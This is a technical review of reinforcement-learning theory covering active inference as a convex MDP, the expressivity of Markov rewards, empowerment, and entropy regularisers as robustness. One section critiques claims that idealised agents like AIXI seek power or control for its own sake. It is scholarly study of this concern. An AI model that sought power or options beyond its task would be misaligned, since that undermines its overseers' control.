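Even when the assumptions hold, the bounds are a poor guide to actual performance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between −1 and 1, and the most favourable values ($C = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $I = 2$), the bound is 360 for the naive planner and 320 for active inference, but no policy in such a problem can lose more than 20. A lower upper bound also does not prove lower regret. Wei calls the bounds conservative. They are more useful for identifying which error the information bonus offsets than for estimating how well an agent will do.

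Sophisticated inference already takes future updates into account, so it has no such error to offset. As Wei points out, only the information bonus then separates it from the Bayes-optimal policy, and that bonus may distract the agent. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ makes the bonus information gain$/\beta$, which vanishes in the limit Da Costa and colleagues use.

Wei suggests that this agreement was to be expected from Wald's complete class theorem, taking the theorem to mean that for any choices and any reward, some prior makes those choices optimal. This overstates the theorem, because when the loss is fixed, no prior justifies always doing the opposite of what a usually reliable sign indicates.

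### When no fixed reward will do

Even if active inference is a belief MDP with a reward, an ordinary reward function may not reproduce it. Whether one can depends on which inputs the reward can take and how we treat the agent's own randomness.

Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, describe a policy by its state–action frequencies. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$, and let $\rho_t(s)$ be the probability of the state alone. Expected reward is linear in these frequencies, since it is the sum of each frequency times its reward. Milosevic and colleagues show that the expected free energy is instead

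$$G = \sum_{t,s,a} \mu_t(s,a)\,\ell_t(s,a) - \sum_t H(\rho_t) + \text{constant},$$

where $\ell_t(s,a)$ is a cost that depends on the agent's preferences and its model. The entropy makes this function curved, and because it enters with a minus sign the function is convex. Minimising it is a convex MDP, a decision problem whose objective is a convex function of the frequencies. The result holds for a fixed model and for policies that respond to the current state. It carries over to policies that depend on the history if the history becomes part of the state.

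A linear function on the set of possible frequencies always has an optimum at a corner, which corresponds to a deterministic policy. A convex function may have its optimum in the interior, where the agent must randomise. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove that for some convex MDPs no fixed reward on states and actions has the same set of optimal solutions.

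Suppose the robot can enter one of two rooms, and its preference prior gives the left room 80% and the right 20%. If $G$ is the KL divergence between the distribution of rooms it enters and this prior, the unique best policy is to go left 80% of the time. A fixed reward makes this policy optimal only if both rooms give the same reward, but then every policy is optimal, including always going right. A 50–50 split also requires equal rewards, so the robot's preferences cannot be inferred from the reward. With stronger preferences, at $\beta = 10$, the robot goes right only about once in a million times, but the best policy is still a mixture and still requires equal rewards.

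This conclusion applies to the expected free energy of a whole policy, where the agent's own randomising adds to the entropy. The standard scheme scores each action separately. Going to the left room has an expected free energy of 0.22 and going to the right room has 1.61, so the best action is always to go left. A fixed reward equal to the log preference has the same optimum. So two researchers can both say their agent minimises expected free energy and still disagree about whether it should randomise.

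A reward can reproduce the convex objective if it changes with the policy. Up to a constant, Milosevic and colleagues give the reward for an action as the average, over the states $s'$ it may lead to, of

$$\log(\text{preference for } s') - \log \rho_{t+1}(s').$$

The second term lowers a state's reward the more often the agent visits it. If the robot splits its time equally, the reward is $\log(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$ in the left room and $\log(0.2/0.5) \approx -0.92$ in the right, so the robot should go left more often. At an 80–20 split, both rewards are zero and the robot has no reason to change. If the rewards were then fixed at zero, every split would give the same total reward, so the reward has to keep adjusting to the robot's visits to hold it at the optimum.

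Zahavy and colleagues solve convex MDPs in a similar way. In each round, one algorithm maximises the current reward, and a second changes the reward in response. The average of the resulting frequencies across rounds converges to the solution. In the two rooms, the robot might go left in four rounds out of five, following a deterministic policy in each round. The "reward" in their title, "Reward is enough for convex MDPs", therefore refers to a sequence of rewards.

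Milosevic and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds, their method's expected free energy is within a constant divided by $K$ of the minimum. On a 5-by-5 grid, the method kept the agent's planned positions spread out, while a reward maximiser with an entropy term took the direct route to the goal. In a second test, their agent learned a model of a 10-by-10 grid faster than a reward maximiser. The design of this test favours active inference because the preferences were uniform, so the reward maximiser had nothing to pursue. When the agent refits its model between rounds of planning, its policy affects the data used to fit the next model. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this loop has a fixed point under a smoothness assumption, but not that the agent reaches it.

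### Tasks that rewards cannot express

The difficulty also arises outside active inference. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

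The clearest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. For instance, a robot passes through two rooms in turn, each with a button A and a button B, and should press A in one room and B in the other. If "A then B" and "B then A" are both optimal, then both buttons are optimal in both rooms. "A then A" and "B then B" are therefore also optimal, so the reward does not exclude these unacceptable policies.

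*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that adding a regulariser to the reward does not make this ranking expressible, but a non-linear function of expected reward can express it. For example, ignoring discounting, one could give a reward of 1 for A and −1 for B and penalise the square of the total. A preference for pressing A and B equally often overall has the same effect and is a convex function of the state–action frequencies. The finite-horizon objective of Milosevic and colleagues would not have this effect because it measures entropy separately at each step.

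Giving the robot a memory also solves the problem. If the state records which button the robot pressed in the first room, a reward for pressing the other one is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a construction of this kind resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. Wei's belief MDP likewise puts the belief into the state, which is why it has a reward function where an MDP on physical states may have none. Another remedy is to use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that this suffices for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

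Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from one of them by a single action, and then uses linear programming to look for a reward that separates the two groups. They applied the test to 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, in environments with a handful of states and actions, and found inexpressible tasks under almost all the conditions they tried. Sets of very dissimilar policies were the least likely to be expressible. These results concern deterministic policies, so they do not cover the robot that should go left 80% of the time. The argument of Zahavy and colleagues covers that case.

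Another of their theorems shows that a task may be expressible by a reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Information gain creates a similar problem for attempts to replace active inference with a reward. Suppose that a robot on its last step can look at a left or a right sign, and that only the left one works. An active inference agent with no preference about which arrow it sees looks left, and so does an agent with a reward for looking left. If an engineer swaps the signs and tells both agents, the active inference agent looks right, because it calculates the information gain from its new model of the signs. The agent with the reward still looks left. No fixed reward for looking left or right can match the active inference agent both before and after the swap. A reward maximiser that could use the information later would switch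 signs too, so an experiment to tell the theories apart should offer information that comes too late to be useful.

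## Regularisers reinterpreted as curiosity or empowerment

Empowerment concerns the influence of an agent's actions on its later observations, the opposite direction from information gain. Some researchers think they have found it in theories that were not designed to include it. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), for example, argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a regulariser in a model of ideal intelligence is an empowerment bonus, and that such an agent would therefore seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. Whether they are right depends on the exact definition of empowerment and on a few lines of algebra.

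### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a utility function that would suit any animal or robot. A bacterium benefits from sugar, a chimpanzee from status and a person from money, and they observed that each of these gives its owner more options. To measure options, they treated an agent's actuators as the sender of a message and its sensors as the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information about its actions $A$ that the agent could make appear in a later sensor reading $S'$:

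$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, and $A$ can be one action or a sequence. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on the state and the dynamics but not on the agent's policy. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that, in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. For example, one-step empowerment is 2 bits in a room with four exits to four different places, and 0 bits in a corridor where the same four movements all lead to one place.

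Empowerment counts actions with the same effect as one action only because it maximises mutual information over action distributions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, the mutual information between action and outcome is only about 0.06 nats, because the odd action is so rare. Mutual information is highest when the odd action has probability one half, which gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, the correct value for two distinct choices.

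Most work on empowerment assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In the earlier example, a robot takes a lift to a random floor, and the floor determines which side the charger is on. "Lift, left" and "lift, right" each lead to charging half the time, so if the final sensor reading shows only whether the robot is charging, choosing between them conveys no information. A robot that can look at the floor before turning can decide whether to charge, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses this closed-loop version and counts whole trajectories instead of end states, so two routes to the same place count as two options.

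In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) distinguish two ways an agent can use empowerment. It can choose its actions so that the next state carries as much information as possible about them, or it can move to states where empowerment is high. An agent of the second kind need not use the options available to it. Salge and colleagues stress that it considers only what it could do, and that the action distribution that achieves the channel capacity is different from the one it acts on.

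### A bound from guessing the action

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the capacity exactly when there are few states and actions. For larger problems, researchers use a lower bound, which Belikov (2026) derives step by step in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an observer sees the state before and after an action and has to guess the action. The observer's guess is an inverse model $q(a \mid s', s)$. Bayes' rule gives the correct inverse model,

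$$p(a \mid s', s) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(s' \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

The mutual information under the policy $\pi$ is the average of $\ln p(a \mid s',s) - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. Adding and subtracting $\ln q$ splits it into two parts:

$$I_\pi(A;S' \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a \mid s',s) - \ln \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a \mid s',s)\,\|\,q(a \mid s',s)\big)\Big].$$

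The KL divergence is never negative, so the first part is a lower bound on the mutual information, which is itself at most the empowerment. The first gap closes when the observer guesses as well as possible, and the second closes when the agent chooses actions in the way that achieves the capacity. Suppose a robot picks among its four movements uniformly:

| | KL gap | Lower bound | Empowerment |
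|---|---|---|---|
| Room, observer ignores the outcome | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Room, observer uses the outcome | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Corridor, best possible observer | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the corridor, the outcome gives no information about which movement the agent made, so the best guess assigns a probability of one in four to each movement, and that guess has no error to correct.

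### Does Self-AIXI have a regulariser?

AIXI, the theoretical agent discussed earlier, plans by searching through all possible futures. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of this search with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a Bayesian mixture $\zeta$ of policies and gives more weight to those that have predicted its own past actions well. It estimates the Q-value of each action on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as $\zeta$ predicts, and takes the best one:

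$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $\xi$ is the agent's mixture of possible environments. Each choice is therefore a small improvement on the behaviour that the agent expected of itself, and $\zeta$ then learns to predict the improved behaviour. Catt and colleagues prove that the value of this policy converges to AIXI's, given a condition they call "sensible off-policy" and conjecture to be normal. They also compared small approximations of the two agents. Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

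Hayashi and Takahashi use a different rule:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a \left\{ Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)} \right\},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. They present the extra term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but they also write that setting $\lambda = 0$ recovers the original agent. The second statement is correct. The definition by Catt and colleagues has no such term, so there is nothing in it to reinterpret, and any result about the term applies to a modified agent.

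The original convergence proof does not automatically cover this agent either, because it assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Hayashi and Takahashi assert that the new term preserves the convergence guarantee but do not prove it.

In their main argument, they identify $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta)$, the average of the log ratio under the optimal policy, with the gap in the bound on empowerment. They argue that as the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the gap closes and "variational empowerment" reaches its maximum. Nobody seems to have published a reply, so the objections that follow are based on the paper's own equations.

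### An inverse model without the outcome

To identify the two gaps, Hayashi and Takahashi need the inverse model to be a policy. They set the probability of the actions given the later history equal to a product of the optimal policy's probabilities, each of which depends only on what came before the action. For a single step this amounts to

$$p(a \mid s', s) = \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

But an inverse model should infer the action from the outcome $s'$, and $s'$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Substituting this equation into the mutual information gives the average of $\ln \pi^*(a \mid s) - \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$, which is zero. In the four-exit room, a correct inverse model assigns probability 1 to the exit the robot took, while a uniform policy assigns it 1/4, which gives the 2 bits. After the substitution, both probabilities are 1/4, so the room scores the same as the corridor.

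For longer sequences the result can be nonzero, but it measures how strongly the agent reacts to what it sees rather than how much control it has. The product compares the probability of the actions given the observations that preceded each one with their probability without those observations. Suppose a robot reads a sign, whose arrow is equally likely to point either way, and then goes through the door the arrow indicates. Its second action is certain given the arrow and has a probability of 1/2 without it, so the formula gives 1 bit. A robot that reads the sign and then tosses a coin to choose a door scores zero, although its choice of door determines where it ends up. The formula therefore measures information that passes from the world to the agent, whereas empowerment concerns information that passes in the opposite direction.

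Empowerment measures control only if the outcome leaves out the agent's record of its own actions. In the notation both papers use, a history includes those actions, so an outcome defined as the later history shows exactly which actions the agent took, even in the corridor. The mutual information would then equal the entropy of the actions, which is 2 bits for a robot moving at random in either place.

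### A better estimate of the same control

If we ignore these problems and treat $\zeta$ as a real inverse model, reducing the KL divergence takes a robot in the room from the first row of the table to the second. The bound rises from 0 to 2 bits, but the robot still has the same four exits. The divergence can also be zero in the corridor, so an agent that only reduces it has no reason to leave the corridor for the room.

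Hayashi and Takahashi write that every reduction in the divergence raises variational empowerment, and that this leads the agent to strategies that give it more control. The first claim is true if the mutual information stays fixed. The second does not follow, because an estimate of the agent's control can improve without the control itself increasing.

Even the best estimate reaches only the mutual information under the policy in use. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, so if one exit is best, it always takes that exit. Its action then has no entropy, so the one-step mutual information in the room is also zero, although empowerment is 2 bits. For parts of the argument, Hayashi and Takahashi replace this policy with a softmax, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. The mutual information is then positive but depends on the rewards.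 If one exit is worth 5 more than each of the others, the agent takes it 98% of the time and the mutual information is about 0.17 bits.

The divergence may also not go to zero. Catt and colleagues prove that the values of the two policies converge, which does not imply that the policies do. Suppose a robot faces two equally good chargers every day, and that AIXI would always break the tie by going left while Self-AIXI always goes right. Both collect the full reward. As Self-AIXI keeps going right, the probability that the mixture $\zeta$ assigns to going left falls towards zero, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta)$, which here equals $-\ln \zeta(\text{left})$, grows without limit.

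### The sign in the action rule

Hayashi and Takahashi's extra term pushes the agent away from the optimal policy when $\lambda > 0$, as they specify, although they say it nudges the agent towards it. Suppose two doors have equal Q-values, the optimal policy goes left 90% of the time, and the mixture is evenly split. With $\lambda = 1$, the term adds $-\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx -0.59$ to the score for left and $-\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 1.61$ to the score for right. The agent goes right because the term penalises actions that the optimal policy chooses more often than the mixture does.

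If the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is deterministic, it gives probability zero to every action but one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every suboptimal action to which the mixture gives positive probability gets an infinite bonus, which no difference in Q-values can outweigh. According to the paper's appendix, however, the term is the same for all actions when the optimal policy is deterministic, and so drops out. That is true of the KL divergence, which averages over actions, but the rule uses each action's log ratio separately.

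Later in the same appendix, $\lambda$ becomes negative. This would correct the rule, since left would gain 0.59 and right would lose 1.61, so the wrong sign may be a slip. But the paper also adds $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta)$ to a loss that the agent minimises. There, a negative $\lambda$ would lower the loss as the mixture moved away from the optimal policy, so the two equations need weights of opposite sign. With either sign, the agent must know $\pi^*$ to apply the rule, and an agent that knew $\pi^*$ could follow it without the rule.

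### Turning the free energy "upside down"

The paper's link to active inference starts from a free energy for a sequence of actions $z$ and its outcome $h'$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z,h')\,\|\,q(z,h')\big) \approx -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(h' \mid z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(z \mid h')}{p(z)}\right].$$

The first term on the right is the error in predicting outcomes. The second, which Hayashi and Takahashi call a regularisation term, is the negative of the lower bound on empowerment. They turn it "upside down" to get a quantity to maximise, which changes nothing because minimising $-x$ is the same as maximising $x$.

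The approximation is the step that changes the objective. If the agent has a perfect model, $q = p$, the left-hand side is zero in every environment, since it is the divergence of a distribution from itself. For a robot that moves at random, the right-hand side is zero in the corridor and −2 bits in the room, so the error is exactly the mutual information. An agent minimising the original free energy has no preference between the two places, while one minimising the approximation prefers the room.

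The error arises because the approximation treats both $q(h' \mid z)$ and $q(z \mid h')$ as factors of one joint distribution, whereas a joint distribution is the product of one conditional and one marginal. The term has the opposite sign in ordinary variational free energy, as does the information gain in expected free energy, so the drive comes from a change to the objective.

### What remains of the power-seeking conclusion

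Hayashi and Takahashi contrast their conclusion with earlier work, such as Alexander Turner and colleagues', in which agents acquire power because it helps them obtain reward later. They think power-seeking can also come directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. In their example, an agent chooses between a region where it has many possible actions and partial knowledge, and one where it has fewer actions and less information. If both give the same short-term reward, an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the first region.

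This is true of an agent designed to seek empowerment, but the paper needed to show that AIXI is such an agent. AIXI also looks beyond short-term reward, so if the first region offers better prospects, AIXI already has the familiar instrumental reason to choose it.

The example also combines control with curiosity, which can conflict. Salge and colleagues write that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore, and that an agent with high empowerment is satisfied even if it knows little about its surroundings. A robot that knows the four-exit room perfectly has plenty of control there and nothing to learn. If the corridor has a window onto an unfamiliar street, a curious robot should go there, while a robot seeking empowerment should stay in the room.

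*Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) presents empowerment as a way to formalise instrumentally convergent goals, which are intermediate aims that help with a wide range of final ones. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity might seek power. This is plausible even without an identity between a regulariser and empowerment, because more equipment permits more experiments, which makes control a means to information. Hayashi and Takahashi call their results primarily conceptual, which seems fair for the warning, but their paper also presents the identity as mathematics.

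Engineers can certainly build an agent that seeks control. Leibfried and colleagues add to the reward at each step a bonus of

$$\beta \ln\frac{p(a \mid s',s)}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $p$ is the correct inverse model for the agent's own policy. Suppose that a robot with $\beta = 1$ must settle in the room or the corridor and will face the same four movements at every step. It chooses the room unless the corridor pays at least 1.39 more per step ($\ln 4$, or 2 bits). This agent gives up reward for control, and the designer could have predicted the exchange rate from the objective. It has to use the exits at random to collect the bonus, however. If one exit is worth 1 more than the others, it takes that exit only 48% of the time on a single step.

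Leibfried and colleagues propose a second objective, which gives the agent a bonus for the empowerment of the state it is in. A robot with this objective can always take the best exit and still receive the full bonus. This objective fits the usual idea of power-seeking better, because the robot values options it never uses.

Even high empowerment is not quite the same as power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which turns on its own light three times out of four and the other light otherwise. The capacity is 0.19 bits. The simplest version of their alternative adds up the person's chances of attaining each possible goal and takes the logarithm of the sum. Someone who knows the buttons can attain either light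 with probability 0.75, so the measure is $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58$ bits. Someone who does not know which button is which has a 0.5 chance of attaining each light, so the measure is 0 bits, although the capacity is still 0.19. Heitzig and Potham prove that in one-step problems like this one, their simplest measure is at least as large as the capacity if the person is fully rational, and note that this guarantee does not hold for people who make mistakes.

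### Entropy of actions and entropy of states

A different reinterpretation confuses the randomness of an agent's actions with the variety of its outcomes. In *Mind Dreamer*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train agents inside a learned model of the world and start imagined episodes from artificially generated states. They claim in an appendix that minimising expected free energy reduces to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises reward plus the entropy of actions.

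The derivation starts from expected free energy and sets the log preference equal to $r(s)/\alpha$ plus a constant. Xu and colleagues then assume a deterministic and perfectly known world, let the information gain go to zero, and obtain

$$G \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(s) - \frac{r(s)}{\alpha}\right].$$

But if the information gain is zero, only the reward term should remain. The term $\ln q(s)$ belongs in the formula if each observation identifies the state exactly, because the information gain then equals the entropy of the state. The formula is therefore correct for a fully observed world, but the reason given for it is wrong.

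The next step replaces $\ln q(s)$ with $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, on the ground of "state-action consistency". This turns the entropy of states into the entropy of actions. For a known current state $s$, the two are related by

$$H(A \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) + H(A \mid S', s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

Action entropy and state entropy are equal if each action leads to its own state with certainty. Suppose instead that two doors lead to room A and a third leads to room B, and the rooms give equal rewards. An agent that maximises the entropy of its actions uses each door a third of the time, so it enters room A two thirds of the time. An agent that maximises the entropy of its states enters each room half the time, however it divides its visits to A between the two doors. At $\alpha = 1$, the first agent chooses A more often than B until B's reward is 0.69 higher than A's. The second chooses B more often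 as soon as B's reward is higher at all.

If actions have random outcomes, state entropy can instead exceed action entropy. A single door that leads to A or B at random gives a state entropy of 0.69 nats with no action entropy. The mutual information between action and outcome does not count duplicate doors as extra options or noise as control. An agent with the bonus of Leibfried and colleagues would therefore divide its time equally between the rooms in the three-door example and would get no bonus from the random door.

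On a standard set of simulated control tasks, *Mind Dreamer* learned 1.67 times as fast on average as DreamerV3, an established method that also trains inside a learned model. That result is evidence for the training method, which readers can judge without accepting the derivation.

### Information as a cost and as a bonus

Some theories penalise mutual information while others reward it. In 2010 Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani proposed that acting well requires information processing. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) measures this processing by $I(S;A)$, the mutual information between the current state and the action, which is a measure of how finely the agent adapts its actions to its situation. An agent with limited capacity must choose the best policy that keeps $I(S;A)$ within that capacity.

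Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reach a similar trade-off by analogy with physics, where a system's free energy balances energy against entropy. As *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains, the cost in their approach is the KL divergence from a prior distribution, and a temperature sets its price. If that prior is a fixed reference policy $\rho$, averaging the cost over states gives

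$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\rho\big)\Big] = I(S;A) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \rho),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is how often the agent takes each action overall. The cost is lowest when the reference is the agent's own average behaviour, and it then equals the mutual information. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015) makes the same point for agents that react to observations.

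These penalties concern how much actions depend on the preceding state, whereas empowerment concerns how much the next state depends on actions. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (Tiomkin and Tishby, 2017) treats both directions. In its formulation, an agent with a specified goal minimises the information that flows from the environment to its actions, while an agent without one maximises the information that flows from its actions to the environment, to prepare for any goal that might arise.

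Suppose that a robot is equally often in each of two rooms, and that each room has a left and a right door leading to different places:

| Policy | Information from state to action | Information from action to next state |
|---|---|---|
| Left in both rooms | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Left in one room, right in the other | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Coin toss in both rooms | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Belikov uses the second case to show that the two quantities can differ. A robot penalised for the first and rewarded for the second would toss a coin, and the theories would not contradict each other. The comparison also shows the error in Hayashi and Takahashi's substitution. For longer sequences, it produced the kind of information in the first column, which they called empowerment.

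The penalty in the first column also depends on what the agent remembers. Tiomkin and Tishby count only the information that the new state adds to the previous state and action. If the robot moves between the rooms in a fixed order and remembers its last step, its memory already identifies the room, so turning left in one room and right in the other adds no penalty.

Despite the opposite labels, both terms encourage randomness:

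$$-I(S;A) = H(A \mid S) - H(A), \qquad I(A;S' \mid S) = H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S',S).$$

An information penalty and an empowerment bonus can produce the same behaviour because both add the entropy of the policy to the objective. Suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms, with a charger worth 1 behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and that the penalty and the bonus are each 1 per nat. A robot penalised for $I(S;A)$, the information its actions carry about which room it is in, chooses the correct door 73% of the time, and so does a robot that receives the empowerment bonus. Moving the second charger to the left door would distinguish them. The first robot would then always go left, since doing so requires no information about the room. The second would still go left only 73% of the time, because it would lose its bonus if its actions became predictable.

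## Equivalences that give guarantees or training methods

The randomness that a regulariser adds to a policy can also protect an agent whose reward function is slightly wrong. A penalty for departing from a reference policy equals the most damage an adversary could do by altering the rewards within certain limits. An engineer can therefore calculate a guarantee in advance, which interpreting regularisers as curiosity or empowerment did not allow.

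### A penalty as a worst case

Suppose an agent maximises its expected reward minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence of its policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_0$. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then subtracts an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward for each action $a$. (A negative amount raises the reward.) The adversary must obey the limit

$$C = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha} \le 1.$$

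Dividing each term of this sum by $C$ gives a probability distribution over actions. The KL divergence of $\pi$ from that distribution cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta(a) \;\le\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \alpha \log C.$$

The left-hand side is the agent's average loss. Since $\log C$ is at most zero, the loss never exceeds the penalty, and it equals the penalty when $\Delta(a) = \alpha\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$. The penalised objective is therefore the agent's expected reward in the worst case:

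$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \min_{\Delta:\,C\le 1}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a)-\Delta(a)\big].$$

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee interpreted single decisions this way in 2014. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to sequential problems, where the limit applies in every state, and to a wider family of divergences.

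With two actions that have rewards of 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and $\alpha = 1$, the best policy under the penalty takes the first action 73% of the time.

| Policy | Expected reward, rewards unaltered | Expected reward, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2 | 1.31 |
| First action 73% of the time | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Each action half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Against the 73% policy, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62. Both actions are then worth 1.62, so the agent has no reason to change its policy. Against an agent that always takes the first action, the adversary can lower the first reward by almost 0.69 by raising the second by a very large amount, because the agent never collects the second. The 73% policy earns 0.27 less than always taking the first action if the rewards are right, but 0.31 more in the worst case.

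Brekelmans and colleagues plotted the adversary's choices in a grid world where reaching the prize gives a reward of 5 and stepping in water gives −1. In the square beside the prize, the adversary lowers the reward for moving onto the prize and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. With a weak penalty, the changes are small and the agent's policy is almost deterministic. The plots illustrate the theorem but do not test it, because the adversary's choices are calculated from the formula.

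### Which errors the guarantee covers

The engineer fixes the set of altered rewards that the guarantee covers by choosing $\alpha$ and $\pi_0$. This set excludes the simplest error, where one reward is overestimated and the other is correct, because the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another. If the first action is worth less than 2 and the second is worth exactly 1, then $C$ exceeds 1 however small the error is. For example, if the first reward is really 1.5, the 73% policy earns 1.37, which is below the guaranteed 1.62. The inequality above still gives a floor for such cases, lower by $\alpha\log C$. Here the floor is 1.34.

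Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a similar result for an entropy bonus. With two actions and $\alpha=1$, the bonus differs from the KL penalty only by a constant $\log 2$, so the best policy is the same. But the corresponding limit on the adversary is $\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)} \le 1$, so the adversary must raise every reward and cannot choose the original ones. The worst case is 2.31, which is higher than either original reward. Eysenbach and Levine accept that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, and they argue in an appendix that a larger bonus may make a policy less robust.

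Brekelmans and colleagues attribute both conclusions to the use of entropy in place of a divergence. With the KL penalty, the set includes the unaltered rewards, and a stronger penalty enlarges it. The disagreement is only about a constant. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem limits $\log\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)}$ to some $\varepsilon$, which they describe as positive. In a single decision, exact equality with their objective needs $\varepsilon = 0$, and any other value lowers the guarantee by $\varepsilon$ for every policy. Setting $\varepsilon = \log 2$ gives exactly the set of Brekelmans and colleagues. The agent earns the same from any given reward function under either description, so a claim that entropy makes a policy "robust" means little until someone specifies the set.

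Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem concerns changes to the environment's dynamics. It requires positive rewards and an agent that trains on a pessimistic version of them,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + H(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the entropy term favours actions whose results are already random. The agent's score on $\bar r$ then gives a lower bound on its reward plus entropy across a set of altered dynamics. The limit that defines this set is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, so a larger entropy bonus should allow larger disturbances. Computing $\bar r$ takes some knowledge of the dynamics, unless they are equally random everywhere.

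This set has the same defect as the one for rewards. By the paper's formulas, the unaltered dynamics belong to it only if every pair of action and possible next state is equally likely. Suppose two levers with rewards of 2 and 1 both lead to the same state. Training on the logarithm of the reward makes the agent pull the first lever two times out of three, a policy with 0.64 nats of entropy. The dynamics would qualify only if the limit were at least 0.69 nats, so the set is empty and the bound gives no guarantee.

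The experiments are more persuasive than this bound. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robot arms with and without an entropy bonus, then changed the task. In one task, the arm pushed a puck to a goal, and an obstacle appeared only at test time. The ordinary policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with the bonus used many routes, some of which still worked. In another, the arm inserted a peg in a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst place to move the hole. Both policies succeeded when the shift was small, but only the one trained with the bonus succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm. When they moved the puck mid-episode, only the agent trained with the largest bonus withstood the larger displacements. When object masses changed, training with a large bonus worked at least as well as two recent methods designed for robustness.

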